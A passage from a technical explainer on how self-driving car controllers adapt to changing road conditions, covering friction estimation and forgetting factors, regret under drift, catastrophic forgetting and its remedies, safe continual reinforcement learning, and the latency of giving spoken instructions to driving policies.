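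The estimate should become less certain during that minute, because the road may have changed. But λ = 0.99 suits a drift of about 0.001 per reading, which would justify a correction of only about 7 percent. After five minutes without information, R is nearly zero, and light braking with φ = 0.1 would overwrite the estimate completely. Dividing the measurement noise of 0.1 by φ gives an error of 1.0 in μ, more than the whole difference between dry asphalt and ice.

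Engineers call this growing over-sensitivity estimator wind-up. *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020) links it to a lack of persistent excitation, which is excitation that continues over time and covers every unknown quantity. Gentle driving can provide persistent excitation for tyre stiffness but not for μ. In an example from *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (2020), such one-sided data make the estimator's measure of uncertainty badly unbalanced.

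*SIFt-RLS* (2024) prevents wind-up by forgetting old information only where new information arrives. In gentle driving, a car using it would keep updating its estimate of tyre stiffness and leave its earlier information about the friction coefficient μ intact. But the stored value of μ may still describe a road the car left ten minutes ago, so the controller should slow the car as the last informative reading gets older, even if the estimate stays the same.

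### Regret against a moving target

The examples so far assume a known rate of drift. Theorists ask how well a learner can do when it knows less, and they measure its performance by regret, the extra cost it incurs compared with some ideal. Traditional regret uses the best single action in hindsight. For a year of driving, that could be one compromise speed that is too slow in July and too fast in December. Dynamic regret uses the best action at each moment:

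dynamic regret = Σ [f_t(x_t) − f_t(x_t*)]

where f_t is the cost function at step t, x_t is the learner's choice and x_t* is the best choice at that step.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, use a variation budget V to limit how much the world can change. For each cost function and the next, they take the largest difference over all possible actions, and they require the sum of these differences to stay within V. The budget can cover a few large jumps or many small shifts. If it grows in proportion to the number of steps T, no method can guarantee that average regret falls to zero. The drifting road is such a case, since practice never reduces the typical error below 0.031.

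If the budget grows more slowly than T, restarting an ordinary learner at fixed intervals is enough to drive the average regret towards zero. For an interval of D steps, Besbes and colleagues prove that

dynamic regret ≤ (T/D) × G(D) + 2DV

with T/D rounded up. G(D) is the learner's regret over one interval against the best fixed action. Frequent restarts waste learning, which raises the first term, while infrequent restarts leave the learner with outdated experience, which raises the second.

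If G(D) = √D and V = 10, the best interval over a million steps is about 855 steps, and the bound is 0.05 per step. With a hundred times more change (V = 1,000), the best interval falls to 40 steps and the bound rises less than fivefold, to 0.24. The table shows how fast the lowest achievable regret grows under different assumptions. A strongly convex cost rises at least as steeply as a parabola on either side of its minimum, and a gradient is the slope of the cost.

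| Cost function | Feedback | Unchanging world | Changing world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | Noisy gradient | √T | V^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
| Strongly convex | Noisy gradient | log T | √(VT) |
| Strongly convex | Noisy cost | √T | V^(1/3) T^(2/3) |

These guarantees limit cumulative loss, so a car that brakes well all winter but crashes once could still satisfy them. A controller with low regret therefore still needs a safe speed limit.

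### When nobody knows the rate of change

Choosing the restart interval requires the variation budget, which nobody knows in advance for a coming winter. Wei and Luo's MASTER method (*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, 2021) does not need it. MASTER schedules copies of an ordinary learner to run for different lengths of time and follows the shortest copy scheduled at each moment. Short copies detect large changes quickly, and longer copies detect small ones. Two statistical tests compare the rewards with the copies' predictions, and MASTER restarts the learning when the difference is too large.

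Wei and Luo prove that the regret grows at the best possible rate in most of the settings they study. Over T steps with L stable periods, it grows as √(LT), apart from logarithmic factors. Fixed windows, constant discounting and regular restarts achieve L^(1/3)T^(2/3) at best, even when L is known. For ten stable periods in a million steps, these expressions give about 3,200 and 21,500, ignoring constants and logarithms.

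Those omitted factors matter a great deal. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, prove that MASTER's tests cannot trigger a restart in a run of fewer than 1.24 billion steps, which is almost four years of continuous driving at ten decisions a second. The regret bound stays above the worst possible regret until about 4 × 10¹⁴ steps, which would take more than a million years at that rate.

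Gerogiannis and colleagues also simulated repeated choices between options whose average rewards changed abruptly. Learners that restarted after a change-detection alarm consistently did better than both MASTER and learners that restarted at random. Because the simulations had stable periods between changes, they are stronger evidence for using alarms to detect sudden changes, such as the first icy bridge, than gradual ones, such as tyre wear. For a car, a slow estimator with a well-tested alarm is more practical than a method whose guarantee applies only after a million years.

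### Tracking in a world that does not change

A learner that tracks keeps adjusting to recent experience instead of converging on a single answer. Sutton, Koop and Silver showed in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (2007) that tracking can do better than any converging method even when the world never changes.

Suppose a car always drives the same route, half of it long stretches of ice and half long stretches of dry asphalt. A controller that can store only one friction value would converge on 0.5, which is wrong everywhere. If it tracks recent conditions instead, its value will be about 0.1 on the ice and 0.9 on the asphalt, apart from a short delay at each boundary. Tracking helps here because the controller's memory is limited. A controller that could store the correct value for every metre of road would not need to track.

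Sutton and colleagues found the same advantage in the board game Go, on a 5 × 5 board. One program evaluated positions with a fixed function learned from 250,000 practice games. The other began each game untrained and simulated 10,000 games from the current position before every move. The second program won 62.5 to 86.5 percent of the matches, depending on how detailed the board patterns were, and used less than half the computing time.

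Long-term knowledge is still useful. Silver later gave a Go program both a permanent memory from practice and a temporary one for the current game. Against another program set to its weakest level, Silver's program won 5 percent of games with only the permanent memory, 18 percent with only the temporary one and 32 percent with both. A car could likewise combine a general winter model with a quick estimate for the street it is on.

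### Learning the learning rate

A controller can also learn its learning rates from experience. Sutton (1992), in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, introduced incremental delta-bar-delta (IDBD), which gives each input its own rate. For a single constant input, the learning rate is α = e^β, and the method adjusts β before each update of the estimate:

β ← β + θ × error × h

Here the error is the measurement minus the estimate, h is a fading sum of recent corrections, and θ sets how fast the learning rate α can change. α rises when successive errors have the same sign, because the estimate is lagging behind, and falls when the sign keeps alternating, because the estimate is following noise.

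Sutton reports that IDBD found the optimal rates on particular drifting tasks. Separate rates would suit a car because a road surface can change within metres, while a tyre wears over months. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) similarly argues for learning slowly about stable parts of the world and faster when they start to change.

A controller that uses IDBD still needs an alarm. With α starting at 0.095, h at 0 and θ at a fairly high 1, the drop from asphalt to ice raises α only to 0.12 by the fourth reading. IDBD learns which quantities tend to change, which helps over many changes but comes too late for the first one. In the 2007 experiments by Sutton and colleagues, IDBD had a large long-term effect on a tracking problem and only a small effect on a comparable converging one.

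### Standard optimisers under change

Neural networks face the same trade-off when their weights change in service. Stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method, moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the latest error. The friction update is a one-number version of it. Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026), in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, prove that, with a constant learning rate α, the average squared distance from the moving best weights is at most a constant times

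start-up error + Δ²/(α²c²) + σ²α/c

where Δ is the drift per step, σ is the noise and c measures how steeply the cost curves. The start-up error fades, but the drift and noise terms remain. A higher rate reduces the drift term and increases the noise term.

Many developers add momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. This smooths noise, but after a change the carried-over steps still point towards the old answer. Sahu and colleagues prove that, when drift is the main problem, strong momentum makes the learner lag for a time no matter how carefully developers tune it. In their experiments, which included a small neural network, more momentum consistently worsened tracking.

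Adam, the default optimiser for large neural networks, keeps one running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, so it has two forgetting factors. In *Adapt or Forget*, Sahu, Hogan and colleagues (2026) compared it with plain gradient descent on four small problems. Adam did better when noise dominated but worse when drift did. The paper's theory compares upper limits on the error, which may not be close to the actual errors, and none of the tests involved a driving policy. Still, the results are a good reason to test both optimisers on changing data before allowing a car to learn in service.

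Developers can also clear an optimiser's running averages after an alarm. This removes outdated gradients but keeps the skills stored in the network's weights. A friction estimator can replace a discarded reading the next time the car brakes hard, but a network that loses its summer driving skills may need a lot of data to relearn them.

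## Retraining for winter without losing summer

Fast adaptation works only if the network can already respond well to the new conditions once it has a good estimate of them. Suppose the friction estimator gives μ = 0.2 when the car brakes in slush, but the car slides in bends as if μ were 0.1. No single value of μ fits both, so a better estimate won't help and the dynamics model has to change. A camera network trained without any images of snow-covered cyclists has a similar problem, as did the quadrotor with the cut propeller.

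The practical sign that the controller needs retraining is a residual that stays high after the estimator has settled. Developers can then update the weights on their own computers over several weeks, or let the car update them as it drives. Either way, training for winter can make the car drive worse in summer.

### How winter training overwrites summer driving

Catastrophic forgetting happens because the same weights serve many situations. Zuffer, Burke and Harandi (2025), in *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, explain that ordinary training on a new task moves the weights away from values that suited the earlier ones. A model with only two learned numbers, b and c, is enough to show this:

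deceleration under full braking = b + c × s

Here s is 1 when the camera detects snow and 0 otherwise. After a summer of training, b is 9 m/s² and c is still 0. On packed snow the car decelerates at 2 m/s², so the prediction is 7 too high. Gradient descent splits the correction equally, lowering b to 5.5 and c to −3.5, because b and c affect the snow prediction equally. The prediction for snow is now right, but the prediction for dry asphalt has fallen from 9 to 5.5. Setting b = 9 and c = −7 would have been right for both surfaces, but both pairs of values fit the winter data equally well.

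On dry roads this car would brake earlier than necessary, which is only a nuisance. Retraining it the next spring on dry roads alone does more harm. This brings b back to 9, but c stays at −3.5 because s is always 0. When snow returns, the model predicts a deceleration of 5.5 m/s² and a stop from 50 km/h within 18 m, but the car needs 48 m.

Mirza, Masana and colleagues (2022), in *An Efficient Domain-Incremental Learning Approach to Drive in All Weather Conditions*, measured forgetting in a network that finds cars, pedestrians and cyclists in images. They trained it on German driving scenes in clear weather, where it scored 91.7 out of 100, then on the same kind of scenes with simulated fog, rain and snow in turn. After one pass through the fog images, its average score for clear weather and fog was 34.0. Even if it had detected nothing in fog, its clear-weather score could have been no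 higher than 68. After a short round of retraining on all three kinds of bad weather, it averaged 39.6 across the four conditions, lower than the 51.8 of a copy trained only on clear weather.

Developers have several ways to prevent this.

| Remedy | What they keep | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Recordings from earlier conditions | Storage, privacy and longer training |
| Penalty on changing important weights | The old weights and an importance value for each | Less room to learn with every new condition |
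| Small added module | The old network and a few new weights | Limited capacity for large changes |
| Separate models or statistics | One set for each condition | The controller must know which condition applies |
| Meta-learned starting point | Weights from which training works quickly | The car must learn again after each change |

### Replaying summer data

Replay mixes old recordings into the new training data. In the two-number model, training on dry and snowy examples together gives b = 9 and c = −7, which is right for both conditions. When Mirza and colleagues trained their detector on all the weather conditions together until it stopped improving, it averaged 97.2, compared with 76.2 when it learned them one after another.

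The main drawback is the storage required. At 20 images a second and 0.2 MB an image, an hour of driving takes up about 14 GB. A manufacturer can store that much for many cars, but an individual car would have to keep only a small sample, and a random sample could easily miss the rare events that matter most, such as a child running into the road. Zuffer and colleagues also point out that stored data can raise privacy concerns, and recordings of someone's daily journeys certainly do.

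Replay can also slow new learning, because part of each update goes towards preserving old behaviour. In the robot experiments described below, one replay method forgot less than any other but earned the lowest reward.

### Protecting the important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs no old recordings during winter training. After the summer training, developers estimate how much each weight matters to summer driving. During the winter training, they add a penalty for changing the important ones. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, write the quantity to minimise as

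total loss = winter loss + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is a weight's current value, θᵢ* is its value after summer, Fᵢ is its importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate Fᵢ, developers run the old policy on a sample of summer situations. For each one, they calculate how quickly the logarithm of the chosen action's probability changes as the weight changes, and they average the squares of these slopes. A weight that hardly affects the summer actions has an importance close to zero and can change freely.

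In the two-number model, s was always 0 in summer, so only b affects the summer predictions. The penalty therefore keeps b near 9, while training moves c to −7.

Storing the old weights and their importance values takes two numbers per weight. For a network with 10 million weights at four bytes a number, that is 80 MB for each past condition, far less than an hour of video. But every new condition adds another penalty, so after many conditions few weights can still change much. The importance values also describe each weight separately and only near its old value, so they can miss the effect of changing several weights at once.

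Neither replay nor EWC can resolve a contradiction in the data. On black ice the camera gives s = 0, as it does on dry asphalt, but full braking slows the car at only about 1 m/s². If dry and icy examples count equally, both methods produce b = 5. The model then predicts a stop within 19 m on ice, where the car needs almost 100 m. The developers have to add an input that distinguishes the two surfaces, such as wheel slip, before they retrain.

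### Adding a small module

Developers can add a small module of new weights that corrects the network's output, instead of changing the whole network. If they freeze the old weights, removing the module restores the summer policy exactly.

*LoRD* (Diehl, Karkus and colleagues, 2024) adds such a module to driving software that predicts traffic and plans a path. The module multiplies the network's internal values by two thin matrices instead of one full matrix. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, a full matrix has 65,536 weights, while two matrices of rank 4 together have 2,048. The module has no effect at first, so training starts from the old behaviour. *LoRD* also uses replay, mixing old driving data with the new.

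When the software had to predict traffic at a new location in recordings from German highways, the approach reduced forgetting by up to 23.33 percent compared with ordinary retraining. In another test, software trained in Boston and Pittsburgh was moved to Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, and the approach improved its driving score by 9.93 percent when it controlled a simulated car. Gains in predicting paths from recordings were a poor guide to gains in driving, so a car maker should test a winter module in closed loop, where the car's own actions determine what happens next. The Singapore result is better evidence for learning a new city than for learning to drive on ice, because switching to left-hand traffic doesn't change the tyres' grip.

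Li, Huang and Li (2026), in *SPLIT*, correct a physical model of a car. They leave the car's mass and dimensions fixed, since engineers can measure these, and learn only the errors in the tyre forces. For this they use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similar stored examples and makes no correction where it has none. They divide the possible driving states into equal regions and update only the region that a new measurement belongs to, so data from a slow bend does not alter the model of fast driving.

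Smaller regions also save computing time, which grows with the cube of the number of examples. One group of 10,000 examples needs about 10,000 times as much computation as 100 groups of 100. In simulations and tests with a real vehicle, this local learning improved the model and the control of the car. But the regions depend on quantities such as speed, steering and torque, not on the road surface. A bend at 30 km/h on ice falls into the same region as that bend on asphalt, so new data can still displace the old.

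### Storing a version for each condition

The most direct way to protect summer performance is to train separate models for summer and winter. Training one cannot damage the other, but the winter model doesn't benefit from later improvements to the summer model, and someone has to collect enough winter data to train it.

Mirza and colleagues store much less. Many image networks rescale their internal values using averages and variances from the training data. Snow shifts these values, so rescaling with the old statistics no longer produces values that suit the later layers. Their method keeps every weight fixed, calculates new averages and variances from a small number of unlabelled snow images, and stores them. The controller loads the snow statistics when it snows again and reloads the originals when the weather clears, which restores the clear-weather performance exactly.

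The stored statistics raised the average over all four conditions from 51.8 to 59.7. The published averages imply that the detector scored about 22 in snow without adaptation and 32 with the snow statistics, while a separate model trained on snow scored about 85. Stored statistics are therefore an easy first response, but heavy snow requires new weights. The tests used artificial snow added to the images, so the scores measure detection and don't show how to brake in snow.

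Both approaches perform worse if the controller loads the wrong version. Mirza and colleagues told the system what the weather was, and suggest that a rain sensor or a separate classifier could do this on the road. When they used the fog version in snow, performance fell much further with the separate model than with the statistics.

### Starting from weights that adapt quickly

Meta-learning looks for starting weights that can be adapted to new conditions in a few training steps. Suppose a model's only weight is its predicted deceleration under full braking, which should be 9 m/s² on dry asphalt and 2 m/s² on snow. When the surface changes, training has to move the weight by 7 m/s² if it starts from the value learned on the previous surface, but by only 3.5 m/s² if it starts from 5.5 m/s².

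Tsuchiya, Balch and colleagues (2024), in *Online Adaptation of Learned Vehicle Dynamics Model with Meta-Learning Approach*, tried this on a one-tenth-scale car. Their method, Continual-MAML, keeps two sets of weights for the dynamics model, the fast weights and the starting weights. The model predicts with the fast weights, which are trained for one step every 80 milliseconds on the last 14 time steps. Every 0.4 seconds, the method takes a trial step from the starting weights on one stored sample, tests the result on another, and adjusts the starting weights so that such a step would work better. When the surface changes, the method resets the fast weights to the starting weights.

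The researchers trained the model on a cement floor, then drove the car around an oval that was half rubber mats and half foam, neither of which was in the training data. A planner used the model to follow the track at 3.2 m/s. They compared Continual-MAML with a fixed model and with ordinary gradient descent, which kept updating a single set of weights. Each method completed ten 18-lap tests. The error combines deviations from the path and from the target speed.

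| Model | Mean error | Range over ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 58.99 | 55.57–61.76 |
| Gradient descent | 48.57 | 44.41–53.67 |
| Continual-MAML | 44.11 | 40.96–46.68 |

Continual-MAML reduced the error by 25 percent compared with the fixed model, but gradient descent alone achieved about 70 percent of that improvement. With the fixed model, the car cut the corners on rubber, probably because rubber grips better than cement and the car turned more sharply than predicted. With gradient descent, the car slowed down in the second half of the foam corner. Tsuchiya and colleagues suspect that it entered too fast with a model suited to rubber and then had to brake to stay on course.

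The experiment is good evidence that the car learns quickly on alternating surfaces, but the car did not return to cement, so the experiment does not measure whether it kept its original skill. Tsuchiya and colleagues leave slippery roads to future work. On ice, the few metres of poor control during relearning could put a car in a ditch.

### Learning new tyres while drifting

Changing a car's tyres alters its response on every road. Engineers at the Toyota Research Institute (TRI) tested the effect of such a change in a drift, a controlled slide in which the car travels partly sideways. Drifting is unstable and normally requires an accurate model, so an outdated model soon causes problems.

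A UT Austin paper, a finalist for an outstanding paper award at ICRA 2023, described a learned tyre model that needed less than three minutes of driving data. Using this model, a customised Toyota Supra drifted at up to 45 mph (72 km/h) and followed its path four times as accurately as with the benchmark model.

In TRI's *Drifting with Unknown Tires* (2024), the controller kept training its model on new measurements during the drive. The model was a neural network that predicted the motion of a full-size, nearly unmodified Lexus LC500. Earlier controllers with physical models had not completed the drift tests in this car. The controller also adapted when the engineers changed the tyres.

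Drifting keeps the tyres at their limit, so it provides far better training data than ordinary driving. For the example car, the change from summer to winter tyres is easier to plan for than ice because the owner knows when it happens. The car can save its summer tyre model in the autumn and reload it in the spring, with a short check for wear.

### When a network becomes harder to train

A network can both forget old skills and lose plasticity, which makes new skills harder to learn. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) treats these as distinct problems.

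*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) brought the second problem to wide attention. The paper showed that in image recognition and reinforcement learning, networks under standard training gradually lost the ability to learn, until they did no better than a shallow network. Researchers have since proposed several causes. Some units stop responding to their inputs, which leaves the network with less usable capacity. Weights can grow so large that further training changes the output very little. An optimiser such as Adam can also keep running averages that suit old data.

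Continual backpropagation, a remedy from the same line of research, resets the weights of units that contribute little, a few units at a time. It doesn't reset a unit again until that unit has been trained for a while. Another remedy, layer normalisation, rescales the values within each layer to keep them in a range where training still works.

Later work suggests that the severity depends on how abruptly conditions change. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, observe that most tests switch abruptly between artificial tasks, for example by giving every image a new random label. When they introduced the new task gradually, the networks kept their ability to learn for much longer. They argue that a small change in the task moves the best weights only slightly, so training can follow them, while a sudden change can leave the weights stuck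 at a poor solution.

One of their methods replaces old training examples with new ones in steps. A car maker could start in October with 10 percent winter data and raise the share each week. Training would still include summer driving, but the share of summer data must stay above zero for the car to keep its summer skills.

In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) let simulated robots update their policies after every step, using only the latest experience. On a slippery floor, a four-legged robot never reached its goal with its original policy. The best version of the update method combined layer normalisation with a limit on the size of each update. It succeeded in 67.6 percent of trials at its peak, but averaged only 27.8 percent over the whole period. With the Adam optimiser, the peak success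 rate was 3.2 percent.

These figures don't apply directly to ice. The study gives the slippery floor a friction coefficient of −1.8, which no real surface can have. The learning phase lasted 1.5 million steps, or almost 21 hours at 20 steps a second. The version with layer normalisation also started from different weights, so better learning in service may not explain all of its lead.

Adding continual backpropagation to the same update limit did not raise the peak on the slippery floor, but it raised the average from 9.7 to 14.7 percent. In another set of simulated robot tasks, *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) found that continual backpropagation generally did no better than the method it was meant to improve, and concluded that the main difficulty there was keeping learned behaviour stable. Vitchutripop and colleagues saw a similar problem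 with a robot arm that had to push a cube to a new position. Their best version reached 78.4 percent success, then fell to around 20 percent as learning continued.

For a car that receives one or two updates a year, forgetting is probably a more urgent problem than gradual loss of plasticity, which the maker can avoid by starting each season's training from the original network and using data from all previous seasons. A car that updates its weights on every journey doesn't restart from the original network unless its designers build that in.

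### Keeping a speed limit while learning

A controller also has to stay safe while it learns. Coursey and colleagues used three simulated robots to test whether methods that prevent forgetting also preserve safety limits.

The first test used Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner. It ran for eight phases of a million steps each, either intact, without its back leg or without its front leg, and returned to each condition at least once. It earned reward for running forward but incurred a cost whenever it exceeded about 3.2 m/s. The second test followed the same design with a four-legged robot that lost two legs at a time and had a speed limit of about 2.6 m/s. In the third, a robot arm closed a tap, pushed a button and closed a drawer, then repeated the sequence. A mug of coffee stood in the way, and the cost was the mug's tilt in degrees.

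Coursey and colleagues compared eight methods. The table shows results for the runner and the arm. Forgetting is the reward lost between leaving a condition and returning to it, as a share of what the robot had gained by learning. Costs are in different units for the two robots, and a lower cost is safer.

| Method | Runner: reward | Runner: forgetting | Runner: cost | Arm: success | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
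| Standard learning (PPO) | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| PPO with replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 | Ran out of memory | – |
| Safe learning (CPO) | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| Safe learning (PPO-Lag) | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 12% | 55,758 |
| Safe learning (CPPO-PID) | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |
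| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 79% | 126,259 |

The researchers developed the last two methods themselves. Safe EWC subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward and adds the usual EWC penalty. On the runner, it reduced the cost by 95 percent and the reward by 22 percent compared with standard learning, and it forgot less. On the four-legged robot, it reduced the cost by 97 percent and the reward by 18 percent.

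On the arm, the same method was safer but had a success rate of only 14 percent, probably because the penalty was so large. Each step above the speed limit subtracts 5 from the runner's reward, while each step with the mug lying on its side subtracts 450 from the arm's. An arm that stays away from the mug avoids that loss but fails to reach the button behind the mug. The arm's costs varied enormously between runs, so small differences in that column mean little.

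Ordinary EWC did not reduce forgetting on the runner. The four-legged robot earned 11 percent more reward with it than with standard learning, but its safety cost rose by 20 percent.

### Why old skills and safety limits conflicted

Ordinary EWC protects the weights that helped earn reward in the past, even if they did so by making the robot run too fast. A car trained to save time could likewise keep approaching junctions quickly because that worked well on dry roads.

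Coursey and colleagues tried to correct this with Cost-Fisher EWC, which gives less importance to weights behind actions that broke the limit, but the runner's cost hardly changed. The reward still favours speed, so leaving those weights free to change does not make them change in a safer direction.

Safe learning methods had a different weakness. They learned to respect the limit by trial and error in one condition, and part of what they learned no longer applied when the condition changed. The rule about the mug stayed the same when the arm moved from the tap to the button, but the robot had to relearn how to obey it. CPO's violations rose sharply after the first switch to the button and rose again after the second.

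Where the penalty enters the training also matters. In one variant, the researchers added the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. This variant had poor safety, and its results match those of PPO with EWC to the last published digit. The match suggests that the penalty had no effect, though the researchers attribute the poor safety to a penalty that was too weak. Gradient descent treats a recorded cost as a constant, so adding it to the loss does not change how the weights are updated.

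All these methods treat safety as a soft constraint: they limit violations on average but still allow some. That may be acceptable in a simulated task with a mug, but not when a car approaches a pedestrian crossing. For a car, it is better to keep the speed limit outside the network that learns. Retraining the policy then doesn't change the formula for the safe speed, although the formula still needs a cautious estimate of friction.

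### Detecting a change and learning from it

In both the scale-car experiment and the robot tests by Coursey and colleagues, the researchers told the learner when conditions changed. The tests therefore measured how well the learner adapted but not how well a system could detect the change, and a car on the road depends on both.

A late alarm could corrupt what the model has retained from earlier conditions. With the 2.7-second detection delay from the earlier example, a model that updates every 80 milliseconds would take about 34 steps on ice before the reset. Continual-MAML would treat measurements from those steps as if they came from the previous surface and use them to adjust its starting weights. EWC has a similar weakness because it calculates each weight's importance from a sample of the old condition. If part of the sample comes from the ice, the penalty protects the wrong weights.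 False alarms also do harm, because each one resets useful learning or adds another penalty.

A simple precaution is to hold new measurements in a temporary store for, say, ten seconds before adding them to long-term memory. If an alarm sounds in that time, the controller discards them or assigns them to the new condition. Bayesian change-point detection would help because it also estimates when the change occurred.

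Some work combines detection with learning. Domberg and Schildbach's model car and the driving system of Filos and colleagues both began learning when a monitor raised an alarm, but neither had protection against forgetting. Vitchutripop and colleagues had their robots learn at every step, which removed the need for an alarm, but did not measure what the robots forgot.

A realistic test would switch a car between asphalt, snow and ice without warning, returning to each surface several times. It would record how long each change took to detect, the number of false alarms, how much skill the controller retained at each return, and every breach of a safety limit.

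Seasonal retraining on the maker's computers is much less demanding because nobody has to recognise the ice within seconds. Engineers can label the recordings afterwards using weather reports, road temperatures and the car's measured deceleration. They can then train on summer and winter data together and test the new version on both before deciding whether to release it.

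## Giving the controller new instructions while it drives

Retraining a car's controller for winter takes weeks, but an owner who has just slid through a junction wants the car to drive more gently on the next street. Like in-context reinforcement learning, re-prompting changes a running controller's behavior without retraining, but it uses a new instruction from a person.

### From the rider's words to the wheels

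Suppose the owner says, "Go slower here, it's icy." A microphone records the words, software turns them into text, and a language model infers what the owner wants, perhaps a top speed of 30 km/h. The planner uses this limit the next time it plans, and the brakes slow the car as far as the tires' grip allows.

Some controllers, such as vision-language-action models, act on the words directly instead of translating them first. They can respond to requests that nobody listed in advance, but a sentence inside a neural network is much harder to check than a number such as 30 km/h, which software can compare with a safety limit before the car acts on it.

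If the owner takes 1.2 s to speak, the software takes 0.8 s to interpret the words, and the car has already committed to up to 0.5 s of actions, the total delay can reach 2.5 s. At 50 km/h, the car can travel 35 m in that time. On ice with μ = 0.1, slowing to 30 km/h takes another 5.7 s and 63 m, so the car reaches the requested speed up to 98 m from where it was when the owner began to speak.

Measured delays are longer. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated car that accepts spoken and steering corrections together. The car carries out the first action of its plan, then plans again with its latest estimate of what the user wants. A later version of the paper reports how long each correction took in user studies. The table adds the delay from committed actions, calculated in the next section for a network that needs 0.1 s per plan.

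| Stage | Assumed | Measured or calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the words | 1.2 s | About 1 s |
| Turning speech into text | Included below | 1–2 s |
| Interpreting the text | 0.8 s | 0.8–3 s |
| Waiting for the next plan | Up to 0.5 s | 0.1–0.6 s |
| Total | 2.5 s | 2.9–6.6 s |
| Distance at 50 km/h | 35 m | 40–92 m |

Including braking, the car would need 103 to 155 m to slow to 30 km/h on ice. Abi Nader and colleagues had not optimised their software for speed, and they expect that smaller models and on-device speech recognition could bring the delay below a second. Even then, the braking alone would take 63 m on ice, compared with 7 m on dry asphalt.

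Speech therefore suits requests about the next street. It is too slow for ice that the owner can see 60 m ahead, and pressing the brake pedal avoids most of these delays.

### Why the car finishes what it has started

Many robot policies choose a sequence of actions at once, called an action chunk. At 20 actions a second, a chunk of 20 covers one second. The controller usually carries out only part of the chunk, often about half according to *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), then takes a new image and plans again. Chunks produce coherent movement and give a large network time to compute, which typically takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds according to *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

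An instruction that arrives just after the network has begun a new chunk has to wait for the following one. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, calculate the delay for a robot that keeps moving while its network computes. If the network needs c seconds per chunk and the robot commits to e seconds of it, the delay lies between c and c + e, and averages

c + e/2

With c = 0.1 s and e = 0.5 s, the delay ranges from 0.1 to 0.6 s and averages 0.35 s, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 5 m. A robot that pauses for each computation, which a car on the road could not do, has a slightly longer average delay of 1.5c + e/2, or 0.4 s. Lu and colleagues shorten the delay by calculating the first actions of a chunk in one step instead of the usual ten, so the robot can start moving while the network computes the rest.

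Committing to fewer actions also shortens the delay, but it can make the behaviour worse. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this on a robot arm picking cubes off a conveyor belt, using two versions of the same policy saved at different points in training. The earlier version did best when it committed to 5 actions at a time, with 71 percent success, and the later one when it committed to 15, with 67 percent. The later version barely moved at the start of each chunk. When it replanned too soon, the scene had hardly changed, so it repeated the slow start and never got going. A car whose braking plans all begin gently could have the same problem each time it replans.

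In the same study, methods that joined successive chunks smoothly did better than methods that only reduced the delay. One of the smooth methods succeeded on the fast belt 13 percent of the time when the robot carried out 20 actions a second, and 93 percent of the time at 30 actions a second. That difference is large, but each figure comes from only 15 trials, so small differences between the methods mean little.

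### When the policy already has the behaviour

When given a new instruction, the policy may switch to a behaviour it already has, misinterpret the instruction, fail to respond to it, or lack the skill to carry it out.

If a snowbank blocks the drop-off point, a Waymo rider can tap a "pull ahead" button in the app to move the car to a clearer spot, a company spokesperson told Hunt (2026) of the news site PhillyVoice. The button has one meaning, so there is nothing for a language model to misread. It uses the car's existing ability to drive a few metres and stop. At 10 km/h, the car needs less than 4 m to brake, even on wet ice. The rider can also contact a support team if the button isn't enough. Waymo gives no figures for how often the first tap finds a suitable place.

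Robot policies can also switch between tasks they have learned if the new instruction comes early. *DeRail* (2026) measured this with five policies in simulation. Each robot began one task and received the instruction for another after 10 to 25 steps. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the robot completed the new task.

| Policy | Switch at step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
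| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1 | 22.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| π0 | 72.2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 13.3 |
| π0.5 | 90.0 | 73.3 | 52.2 | 34.4 |
| Fast-WAM | 82.2 | 56.7 | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 94.4 | 82.2 | 67.8 | 58.9 |

The best policies switched reliably to new instructions at step 10, but all five did much worse by step 25. On a second set of tasks, every policy succeeded in less than 1 percent of the latest switches. The researchers discarded the rest of the old action chunk and cleared any stored context at each switch, so actions already planned do not explain the decline.

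### Why a policy ignores a new instruction

The *DeRail* experiments suggest that the camera image is an important cause. In training, a gripper close to a bowl almost always went on to grasp it, so the policy learned to continue with the action that usually followed such an image. Even a policy trained on the instruction "remain still" often kept moving the robot towards the object when given that instruction in the middle of a task. A car should therefore have a stop control that acts on the brakes without going through the learned policy.

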